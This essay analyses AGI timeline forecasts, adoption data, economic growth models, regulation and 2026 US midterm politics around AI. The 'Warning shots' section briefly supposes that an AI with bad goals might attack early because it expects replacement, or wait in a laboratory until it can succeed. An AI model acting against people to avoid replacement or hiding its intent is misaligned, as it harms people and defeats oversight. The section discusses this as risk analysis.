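|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they list several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation that might be among the last to be automated. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may have led them to give later dates. Some may have considered physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", and some may have thought about adoption despite being told not to.

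Regulation could have affected the answers only through that last route, or if respondents expected it to disrupt science, and the survey can't show how many years either accounts for. The answers depend on how the question was worded. Respondents asked how likely the task milestone was by given years put it 34 years away, while those asked when it would reach given probabilities put it 17 years away. The gap between tasks and occupations is also much smaller for the 10% dates, which are 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

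The survey is now three years old, and some of its forecasts now look wrong. Respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems, and it has since solved some famous ones. The occupations they named as among the last to be automated were most often in computing and mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's newer median forecast for AGI, 2050, covers only non-physical work. It has no counterpart for the full automation of labour, and nobody has yet replaced the 2116 figure with a comparable one.

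### Alexander's diffusion gap

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates the diffusion gap, the time from when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when it does at least half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it is shorter than ten. He starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. He halves that figure because AI has so far spread faster than the PC by nearly every measure.

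He also expects superhuman AI to arrive before human-level AI has finished spreading. His median forecast is that it will take four years to get from AGI to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. If so, a country's AI companies could have systems far better than any lawyer while the country is still debating whether AI may practise law.

The comparison with the PC casts doubt on Alexander's view that regulation accounts for almost all of the chance of a gap longer than ten years. The PC faced hardly any regulation but still spread slowly, because companies had to buy software, hire technicians and change how they worked. Blaming a long gap almost entirely on regulation assumes that AGI removes these other obstacles.

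Existing licensing rules also seem too narrow to produce such a long gap. Even if they closed a third of knowledge-work jobs to AI completely, AI would reach the halfway mark by doing three-quarters of the rest. A delay of more than ten years would probably require new rules that protected jobs in general, or liability so strict that companies avoided AI even where no licence was required. A forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* considers something like this possible, and names the policy response as a main source of uncertainty for the next five to ten years.

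### Does the driverless taxi comparison hold?

Alexander cites Waymo's five-year delay as evidence that regulators give way fairly quickly. Comparing Arizona with California provides a rough check. Arizona welcomed driverless cars early, and Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. California's regulator allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco, at any hour, in August 2023. Part of this 34-month gap was technical, because San Francisco is harder to drive in than the Phoenix suburbs. Google started the project in 2009, so even in Arizona the technology took about eleven years to reach the public.

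Five years is therefore a fairly generous estimate for San Francisco, though not for places that kept driverless taxis out for longer. The history also supports Alexander's view that success where the rules are loose helps win permission elsewhere. AI has an advantage over driverless taxis because using it in many office jobs requires no approval, and software doesn't require a fleet of new vehicles.

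Driverless cars are a weaker comparison for licensed professions such as law and medicine. Regulators can count crashes per million miles, but nobody has an equally simple measure of good legal advice. Lawyers and doctors also have much more say over who may practise their professions than taxi drivers had over driverless cars.

Adoption also takes time after regulators give permission. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from less than 1% in late 2024. If the forecast is right, driverless cars will still provide well under half of those trips ten years after Waymo's Phoenix launch. Alexander's five years covers only the legal part of his diffusion gap, which measures the whole delay.

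### Can AI install itself?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect very large effects, but over decades. New methods have to become products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change around them, and each step limits how fast adoption can happen. Electric motors did little for factories until owners redesigned the buildings and the work. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate to its developer but missed two-thirds of cases in an outside study. Failures like that give hospitals good reason to adopt AI slowly, even where no rule requires it.

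In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan accept more of the case for fast progress. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they still think human and organisational change will determine the speed of AI's effects. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This last point is partly about capability, because if AI cannot do the open-ended parts of a job, AGI has not arrived and Alexander's diffusion gap has not begun.

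Alexander replies that AGI could do the work of adoption itself. A company that bought computers needed an IT department, security experts and specialist software. AGI could provide all of these, begin connecting itself to the company's systems the day after the contract was signed, and plan the staff training. This would remove much of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, as Dwarkesh Patel's comparison with hiring a human employee also suggests. It would do less to reduce delays caused by a hospital's need for evidence from real patients, or by a manager who doesn't want the department to shrink.

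The adoption data show that AI use is widespread but light. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively use AI, with higher rates among younger and more productive firms. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly, but on average for only about 1.5 hours a week. Over 80% of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity in the past three years. Over the next three, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%.

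Adoption figures depend heavily on who answers the survey. A US Census Bureau survey, whose respondents were mostly not executives, put business use at about 9% in 2024, and another survey's figure was almost ten times as high. The executives' answers are also nearly a year old. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about 3.5-fold between the first and third quarters of 2026, so use has probably deepened since. These data can't refute Alexander, because no AI in early 2026 could have run its own installation. But they do show that a company can count as an AI adopter in surveys long before AI does much of the company's work.

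### What economists expect if AI advances quickly

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and others how the US economy would change under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks and is as cheap and reliable as they are. The researchers told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties could delay its use. Each respondent's answers therefore include their own allowance for these delays.

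| | GDP growth, 2045–2049: overall forecast | GDP growth: rapid progress | Labour force participation, 2050: overall forecast | Participation: rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

About 62% of American adults are in the labour force now. Karger and colleagues attribute a little over half of the forecast fall to 55%, or roughly ten million jobs, to AI, and part of the fall comes from an ageing population. An extra percentage point of growth a year would make the economy about 25% larger by 2050. Even with AI that outperforms people at most tasks, the median economist expects slower growth than the 4.06% a year the US averaged during the post-war boom, between 1951 and 1973.

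Economists most often attributed their modest growth forecasts to slow and uneven adoption, citing electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. The survey did not separate delays caused by rules from other delays, so it cannot test Alexander's claim about regulation.

A simple formula shows where adoption enters this kind of forecast:

productivity gain = share of work AI can affect × share of that work worth automating × cost saving.

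Daron Acemoglu's 2024 forecast assumes that AI could affect about 20% of work over ten years, that 23% of that work would be worth automating, and that automating it would cut its costs by 14.4%. Multiplying these gives a total productivity gain of 0.66%, or roughly 0.07% a year. A rule that kept AI out of half the work worth automating would halve the gain. Even if businesses automated all the work AI could affect, the gain would be only 2.9% over the decade, so Acemoglu's low forecast depends at least as much on modest assumptions about AI's abilities as on slow adoption. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* notes that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with different inputs and reached a very different result. Karger and colleagues give Aghion and Bunel's range as 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year.

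There is also a lot of uncertainty around the medians. For rapid progress, the economists' typical 80% interval for growth in the late 2040s runs from 1% to 7%. Their pooled forecasts give about a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults will be in the labour force by 2050. Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mostly from different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, and less from different views of how fast AI would progress. Agreeing on an AGI date would therefore not resolve most of their disagreement about the economy.

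Economists gave the rapid scenario an average of 14%, but this figure needs careful interpretation because they were predicting which of three scenarios a panel of experts would choose as the best match, with no option for "none of these". Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute reworded the results in its earlier panel report after criticism of a similar question. The survey also closed in February 2026, before the evidence of faster AI research at Anthropic appeared.

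Two decades after AI has surpassed people at most tasks, even the top of the economists' interval for annual US growth is less than a quarter of the 30% that Matthew Barnett requires for AI to count as transformative. If the economists are right, a forecast of transformative AI in Barnett's sense should be decades later than a forecast of AGI. Alexander, by contrast, expects explosive growth in the late 2030s and early 2040s.

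More recent views are just as far apart. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which roughly four in five respondents in every group thought the world would change little between 2026 and the end of 2030. It also describes an argument by Anthropic's Jack Clark that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under "singularity-like conditions", a prospect he called outlandish. The economists' overall forecast implies an economy of about that size in 2050.

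## How usefulness, commercial pressure and regulation affect one another

Forecasters usually estimate AI's usefulness, companies' spending and government rules one at a time, but each affects the others. Useful AI earns revenue that pays for more compute. It also displaces workers, causes accidents and uses electricity, which makes voters want rules.

| Link | Effect on the AGI date | Evidence so far |
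|---|---|---|
| Useful AI earns revenue, which pays for compute | Earlier | Strong: AI companies' revenue and computing bills have both grown fast |
| Slow adoption holds back revenue | Later | Mixed: most firms use AI lightly, but revenue keeps rising |
| Economic dependence makes restraint costly | Earlier | Weak: mostly models and scenarios |
| Fear of a rival's lead discourages restraint | Earlier | Weak: mostly models |
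| Job losses, incidents and electricity bills raise demand for rules | Later, if the rules slow development | Strong for public opinion, weak so far for national laws |

### How rules and voters affect the supply of compute

In GATE, expected gains are enough to bring in investment, but real companies also need sales, or lenders who expect sales. A rule on the use of AI can therefore slow its development by reducing sales. If a developer spends a fixed share of its revenue on compute, licensing rules that keep it out of a quarter of its market leave it with a quarter less compute. If its compute grows 2.2-fold a year, that puts it about four months behind. Investors who expect the rules to relax might lend it the difference.

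Opposition to data centres affects compute more directly. Hashim (2026) reports in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that US voters passed more than 30 ballot measures to restrict data centres in November 2026. Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US data-centre capacity. If moratoria stopped that whole share for a year, compute would grow 1.66-fold instead of 2.2-fold for a developer that builds only in the US, again putting it about four months behind. The real delay would probably be shorter, since companies can build elsewhere. Revell (2026) reports in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that analysts still expect AI capital spending to hold up in 2027.

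### The cost of restraint in RAND's growth model

How much would a country give up by holding AI back? Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for RAND, compared two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps people do their work. In "Agent World", AI agents can replace workers and researchers, and can copy themselves. Productivity rises with new ideas, which get harder to find, so growth depends on adding researchers. The size of the human population limits this in Tool World. In Agent World,

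research effort = human researchers + ψ × AI researchers,

where ψ is the number of human researchers that one AI researcher is worth. A country can then expand its research by buying compute.

Across 1,000 simulations with different inputs, Agent World grew by 5.8% a year on average and Tool World by 2.0%, a difference of 3.8 percentage points. The median difference was 2.6 points. By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average 3.55 times as large as Tool World's, but a few extreme runs account for much of that. Compounding the median growth rates over 20 years makes it only about 1.65 times as large. In about 2% of runs, Tool World grew faster because Agent World had too little compute or inefficient agents.

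AI agents added little to growth when they made up less than a quarter of the research workforce. When they made up at least 90%, annual growth by 2045 was over 25 percentage points higher in Agent World than in Tool World. A government that let AI assist researchers but not replace them would therefore forgo most of the gain, so limits on automated research face the strongest economic pressure. These limits are also the most likely to delay AGI.

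Sytsma also estimated the value of agents being able to start copying themselves sooner. At a discount rate of 8%, the median value of one year sooner is 60% of annual GDP, with a 90% range from 20% to 380%. The median works out to about 5% of annual GDP for each month, or $1.4 trillion for the US. If AI companies expected to keep even 1% of this, each month would be worth $14 billion to them.

These figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The model assumes that AI safety is solved and that agents reliably do what their users want. It also leaves out mass unemployment, energy shortages and foreign rivals, and treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour. If agents are unsafe, Tool World can easily become the better option. To make up for its slower growth, it would need safety or other benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 years of 2025 output, depending on how risk-averse the country's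 planner is. A 10% chance of losing all output at the start would cancel Agent World's advantage under the study's formula for its least risk-averse planner, and a smaller chance would be enough for more risk-averse planners.

### When a lead lasts

A country that holds back alone may also fall behind a rival. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, modelled a leader and a follower that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Wider use helps the leader improve its AI, better AI encourages wider use, and the extra income pays for hardware. Meanwhile the follower copies the leader's technology and catches up in adoption. If hardware is plentiful and AI does not speed up its own improvement, the lead keeps growing when

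β × ρ > q × u.

β measures how much use improves AI, and ρ measures how much improvements in AI increase use. Without these effects, a lead in quality would fade at rate q and a lead in use at rate u. Suppose β and ρ are both 0.3, and q and u are both 0.25. Then βρ is 0.09, which is greater than qu at about 0.06, so the lead grows. If slow adoption halves ρ, βρ falls to 0.045 and the lead fades. A government that worries about its lead therefore has a reason to loosen rules on use as well as rules on development.

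The gap closed in about 20% of the simulations. The leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years in 39% to 62% of them, depending on the length of the initial head start and how quickly capital adjusted. These shares depend on the range of inputs that the model samples, so they are not probabilities. About five-eighths of the simulations assumed that a lead in AI quality feeds on itself, as it might if AI automated AI research, and these simulations produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps.

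Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich, for example by restricting the leader's access to chips. Strong restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases where better AI did not speed up further improvements in AI, but in only 12% of the cases where it did. Acting early generally helped more than acting forcefully later.

The model leaves out misuse and loss of control, but it still shows why governments might disagree about a pause. A country that stops for a year can recover its position if leads usually fade, but could lose it permanently if AI progress speeds up further AI research. In the second case, AI is also most likely to advance faster than safety work, so the reasons to race and to slow down are both strongest.

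### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Companies and investors have already spent heavily to influence the rules. AI developers and a few executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The money went to both sides. The table combines fundraising figures from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* with results from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*:

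| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Prominent backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Raised before the final weeks | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spent | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
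| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The win rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Its best-known success was defeating Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary. It spent $8 million on that race, while Public First spent $15 million on the losing side. The victory drew protests from OpenAI employees, and Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the industry's groups changed tactics as voters in both parties turned against them.

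Public opinion probably matters more than the money. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports from the same poll that AI and data centres were a major or crucial factor for 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) describes candidates in both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. However, Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside local races and ballot measures. Money can still help opponents of regulation, since blocking a bill in Congress is much easier than passing one.

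### What the new Congress may do

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong law within months, requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models. With 55 or 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need four or five Republicans to reach the 60 votes required to end debate. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes, including at least eleven Republicans. President Trump recently wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", but Hashim thinks he might sign a bill anyway after his party's heavy defeat.

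The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* is more doubtful and treats gridlock as a real possibility. Democrats disagree about whether to rely on licensing, liability or taxes, and attention will soon turn to the 2028 elections. They could attach AI rules to a must-pass bill, such as the annual defence bill. Even then, regulators would need time to implement the law, so the election has changed the outlook for the 2030s more than for 2027 or 2028.

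Some Democrats also want to end a tax break that lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment at once. Ending it would probably have little effect on AGI timelines. With a 21% tax rate and a 10% discount rate, spreading the deduction over five yearly instalments is like making chips about 3.5% more expensive. At 2.2-fold annual growth, that would delay a developer by about two weeks.

Congress can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature. House Democrats have already asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. More reports would give the public more reasons to worry. WilmerHale says a major cyberattack using AI could speed up legislation and make more sweeping laws possible.

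### The antitrust suit

Companies that want to slow down together also face a legal risk. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who responded to a question from the chamber opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

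Even if the suit fails, it gives executives a reason to be careful about promising to slow down if their rivals do. A law that limited every developer would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement. The suit therefore makes a voluntary slowdown less likely, so any slowdown would depend more on governments.

### Does a later AGI date help regulators?

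If AGI arrives in 2035 instead of 2029, governments will have six more years to pass laws, hire specialists and learn from incidents. More voters will also have seen how AI affects their jobs and bills.

But companies can use the same years to become indispensable. *The future of AI: Five possible scenarios* describes one future in which a handful of firms control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them. In another, European governments hesitate to restrict open models because public services already rely on them. These scenarios are only illustrations, but dependence does raise the cost of some rules. If work that relies on AI makes up 1% of a country's output and has no substitute, a six-month shutdown costs 0.5% of a year's output, rising to 5% if such work makes up 10%. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, they had been on sale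 for only three days, so customers had had little time to become dependent on them.

If governments limited the training of new models, investors who had paid for data centres in the hope of better models would lose money and lobby against the limit. But unlike a withdrawal of existing AI, the limit would let hospitals, banks and other users keep the AI they have. A later AGI date therefore probably helps governments that want to slow development, provided they use the time to prepare, but it makes it harder to withdraw AI that is already in wide use.

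Dependence on AI and its unpopularity can also grow together. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* describes AI as the driving force behind the US economy, yet only 26% of voters feel positive about it and 46% feel negative. RAND's competition model has a similar tension. Sytsma notes that slower investment gives followers more time to respond but also gives the leader more time to consolidate.

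### Warning shots

A disaster could change the politics much faster than a gradual rise in public concern would. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander puts the probability at 50% that a "warning shot" will come before humans lose any plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. By a warning shot he means an AI disaster or near-disaster that scares people as much as the September 11 attacks or COVID-19 in March 2020 did.

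Alexander expects AI's intelligence to improve faster than its common sense, so an AI might attempt something terrible long before it could succeed. Even a rational AI with bad goals might act on a small chance of success, because its developer will probably replace it soon. But people may give AI control of dangerous systems only slowly, and a superintelligent AI in a laboratory could be clever enough to wait. Slow adoption may therefore weaken regulation as well as revenue, because AI that controls little can cause few of the visible disasters that would prompt regulation.

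Alexander's 50% is the chance of a warning shot before humans lose the ability to stop AI, which his median forecast puts ten years after AGI arrives. Many of the warning shots he has in mind would therefore come too late to delay AGI. His 40% chance that the US and China agree on a well-designed pause covers the same period, so the pause could also come too late to delay AGI.

His AGI dates assume no such pause. Suppose a quarter of that 40%, or a 10% chance, is for a pause that starts soon and lasts for decades. His no-pause forecast then applies in only 90% of cases, so it must reach 56% for the overall probability of AGI to reach 50%. That moves the median from 2034 to about 2036. If the full 40% were for such a pause, the no-pause forecast would have to reach 83%, which happens only after 2045.

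### When multiplying gives the wrong answer

Suppose AGI by 2031 requires AI useful enough to pay for its own compute, which has a 50% chance, and no strict limit on development, which has a 60% chance. Multiplying gives 30%. This is correct only if useful AI is neither more nor less likely to face a limit. The correct calculation is

chance of both = chance that AI is useful × chance of no limit if AI is useful.

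The answer depends on how governments react to useful AI:

| Reaction | Chance of a limit if AI is useful | Chance of a limit if it isn't | AI is useful and has no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Alarm | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Dependence | 20% | 60% | 40% |

All three rows have the same overall 40% chance of a limit, but the final result doubles from the second row to the third. Multiplying the two estimates overstates the chance of AGI by 2031 if useful AI mainly frightens voters, and understates it if useful AI mainly makes governments reluctant to restrict it.

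Alexander avoids this mistake with his own estimates. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs humans can't stop will want to eliminate humanity. He keeps his estimate of the risk near 20%, rather than lowering it to 12% (0.6 × 20%) to account for a 40% chance of a pause, for two reasons. A pause is more likely in worlds that were already safer, where AI advances slowly and warning shots come first. He also expects a pause mostly to postpone the danger.

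### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast that AGI will arrive soon can attract investment, which brings AGI closer, but it can also prompt regulation, which delays it. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts of a late arrival can discourage investment or make governments complacent. Suppose a forecast of AGI in 2029 attracts enough investment to bring AGI six months closer, but also alarms governments and raises the chance of a two-year halt from 20% to 35%. The extra expected delay is 0.15 × 24 months, or 3.6 months, so publishing the forecast brings AGI 2.4 months closer on average. If the chance of a halt rose to 50% instead, publication would delay AGI by an average of 1.2 months.

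Nobody has measured either effect for a real AGI forecast, but warnings about AI do seem to reach campaigners. Riccardi reports in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028* that Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that spent $6.5 million on candidates who favour more regulation, is starting a $1.1 million research project on how to talk to voters about AI. The announcement followed new warnings about AI that builds new versions of itself, though the group also had electoral reasons to act.

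Forecasters also influence one another. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they may all make the same mistake. Ten similar forecasts from people who read each other's work are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones, but governments and investors may respond as if the forecasts were independent.

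## What these factors change in forecasts for 2027 to 2030

The same rule can move one forecaster's median by a few months and another's by several years. The illustrative calculation below starts from real forecasts, but the chance of a rule, its starting date and its strength are assumptions.

### One rule applied to two forecasts

In August 2026, Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 at full speed. Suppose the chance is 30% by January 2028 and then rises evenly, by 1.25 percentage points a month. Suppose also that there is a 25% chance of a strict rule that starts in January 2028 and makes progress six times slower, roughly what the AI Futures Project expects if a company loses 90% of its research compute. Two years under the rule then bring only four months of progress. That adds 5 points, so the chance by January 2030 is 35% with the rule. Weighting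 the two cases gives

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 35% ≈ 54%.

The rule moves the median by four months, from May to September 2029. Halstead's actual median was January 2029, so the real curve must rise faster in 2028 than this one. A curve with that median also gives 54%, but the rule moves its median by six months instead of four.

Scott Alexander's forecast on Astral Codex Ten is for AGI, a harder milestone. It rises much more slowly, from 25% at the end of 2027 to 50% at the end of 2034. The same rule lowers his probability of AGI by January 2030 only from 32% to 31%, but it delays his median by almost three years, to late 2037. Near the median, each lost percentage point delays Alexander's forecast by about six months, compared with about one month for Halstead's.

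Alexander's median moves this far only if the rule lasts for nearly ten years. If the government lifts it sooner and progress returns to full speed, his median is mid-2036 for a five-year rule and mid-2035 for a two-year rule. Halstead's median would be the same in all three cases because it comes before the rule ends.

### Adding a spending slowdown

Suppose that growth in compute halves in January 2028 and AI progress slows in proportion, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model. If the rule also takes effect, it slows progress by a further factor of six.

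| Case | Halstead: Automated Coder by January 2030 | Halstead: median | Alexander: AGI by January 2030 | Alexander: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 60% | May 2029 | 32% | End of 2034 |
| 25% chance of the rule | 54% | September 2029 | 31% | Late 2037 |
| Spending slowdown | 45% | September 2030 | 29% | End of 2041 |
| Both | 42% | May 2031 | 28% | Mid-2047 |

The last two rows probably count part of the slowdown twice. The AI Futures Model already includes slower growth in compute, and Alexander gives a worldwide compute shortage around 2028 as one reason AGI might come late. These rows therefore add a further slowdown to the one each forecaster expects.

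The slowdown lowers Halstead's 2030 figure by 15 points and the rule lowers it by 6. They differ mainly because the calculation treats the slowdown as certain, and the rule would need a 60% chance of taking effect to match it. Making the rule stricter would change little by 2030, since even a complete stop would lower the overall figure by only about one more point. The figure depends much more on how strongly slower spending holds back progress. If AI researchers made up for half of the lost speed, the slowdown would lower the figure by only 7.5 points.

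A 25% chance is also probably too high for such a strict rule. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 25% chance to a far milder event by 2028, a restriction on the first release of one AI system. If the strict rule has a 10% chance, Halstead's figure falls only to 57.5%.

The starting forecast matters more than any of these adjustments. The AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, so Halstead's August figures are out of date. If the chance of an Automated Coder were 75% by January 2028 and 90% by January 2030, the rule would lower the 2030 figure by only about 3 percentage points and the slowdown would lower it by 7.5, because an Automated Coder would probably arrive before either began.

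### What a later AGI date leaves unchanged

Revenue, spending, job losses, security incidents and demands for new laws can all grow for years even if AGI is late, because they depend largely on existing AI and how many people use it.

Revenue is the clearest case. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. If that revenue triples again by August 2027, it will pass $300 billion. The paper argues that AI would then become a trillion-dollar industry even if its capabilities stopped improving that month, because more customers would keep adopting it.

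Growth may already be slowing within the year. Combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter, but the next doubling took about four months. Comparisons between the two companies are also imprecise because, when customers buy through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its own share.

The table below shows other near-term effects, using three surveys of the same expert panel, including the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. It also uses the sum of S&P Global's regional forecasts (2026) and the odds on questions related to Metaculus' *Total OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI annualized revenues 2025* (2024).

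| Subject | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic has revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027 | 55% | Metaculus, June 2026 |
| Companies worldwide spend at least $700 billion on AI in 2029 | 95% | Metaculus, June 2026 |
| Revenue from AI infrastructure | $1.16 trillion in 2030, up from $336 billion in 2025 | S&P Global, May 2026 |
| Capacity of very large data centres | 92 gigawatts at the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024 | Forecasting Research Institute experts, late 2025 |
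| AI's share of US electricity use | 7% in 2030 | *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025 |
| Share of US working hours that AI assists | 18% in 2030 | *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025 |
| Share of new hires at 15 top technology companies who have at most a year's experience | About 7% through 2040 | Forecasting Research Institute experts, late 2025 |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI | $35 billion in 2028 if AI progress is slow, $50 billion if it is rapid | Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 |
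| An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | About 16% by 2031 | Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 |
| The US, UK or EU restricts the first release of an AI system on safety grounds | 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 | Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 |

The 55% chance of $100 billion in revenue now looks too low. Anthropic's third-quarter sales came to about $68 billion at an annual rate, so it would reach $100 billion if its 2027 sales averaged 47% above that rate.

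S&P Global's figures imply that the market will grow 28% a year. Capital spending at the five largest companies is currently growing much faster than that, so the S&P forecast seems to include a sharp slowdown before 2030. The market still more than triples in that forecast, so a forecaster can expect spending growth to slow without expecting spending to fall.

A late AGI date would not by itself bring back entry-level jobs in technology. Recent entrants made up 15% of new hires at the top companies in both 2019 and 2023, but only 7% when the institute ran its survey. Some respondents thought that AI and contractors would keep the share low, while others blamed the wider economy. AI already in use could keep it low without being able to do a whole job. Across the economy, however, executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to cut employment by only 0.7% over three years.

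Experts expect cybercrime losses to keep growing even if AI progress is slow. Reported losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Slow progress would therefore avoid only about half of the increase expected under rapid progress. The panel's medians were a 62% chance of a major AI-driven event by 2050 and, if one occurs, a 25% chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying them gives a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. Experts most often expected a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, neither of which requires AGI.

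Some laws already have dates, such as the EU's postponed rules for high-risk AI systems, which start in December 2027. Governments also have little reason to wait for AGI before they deal with cyberattacks or electricity bills. Some experts expected a government to restrict the release of an AI model soon. They pointed out that Anthropic had chosen to withhold its Mythos model, which suggested to them that AI was already dangerous enough to justify restrictions. Others thought that such restraint by companies would make government action less necessary.

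State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) predicts that at least one US state will require businesses to accept cancellations and claims from customers' AI agents by 2027. It also predicts that Visa or Mastercard will decide who is liable for an agent's purchases, and that an AI-led cyberattack will steal a leading laboratory's complete model. The report gives no probabilities, so even if the predictions prove accurate next year, that would not show how confident a reader should have been.

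### How AI 2027 has held up

The *AI 2027* scenario is detailed enough to check against real events. For each numerical prediction, the AI Futures Project calculates how fast events are moving compared with the scenario. A score of 75% means that nine months of the scenario's progress takes 12 months in reality.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, from February 2026, put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, but seven of the 15 were about compute, so the project preferred to average over categories. By August the project's estimate was 70% to 90%, but it had dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and compute, so the two estimates are not strictly comparable.

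If the pace stays constant, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%. In February, the project calculated that at a constant 65%, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When it allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, the period became mid-2028 to mid-2030. This delay of up to a year is somewhat less than the 16 months that the spending slowdown adds to Halstead's median in the calculation above.

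The scenario's economic predictions have been fairly accurate. Revenue was below the prediction at first but later exceeded it. AI agents for everyday errands struggled to find users in 2025, as the scenario predicted, while coding agents became valuable. Anthropic's Claude Code was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025. The scenario overestimated the leading company's advantage, giving it a lead of three to nine months, whereas the project judged the real gap between the top American companies to be two months at most.

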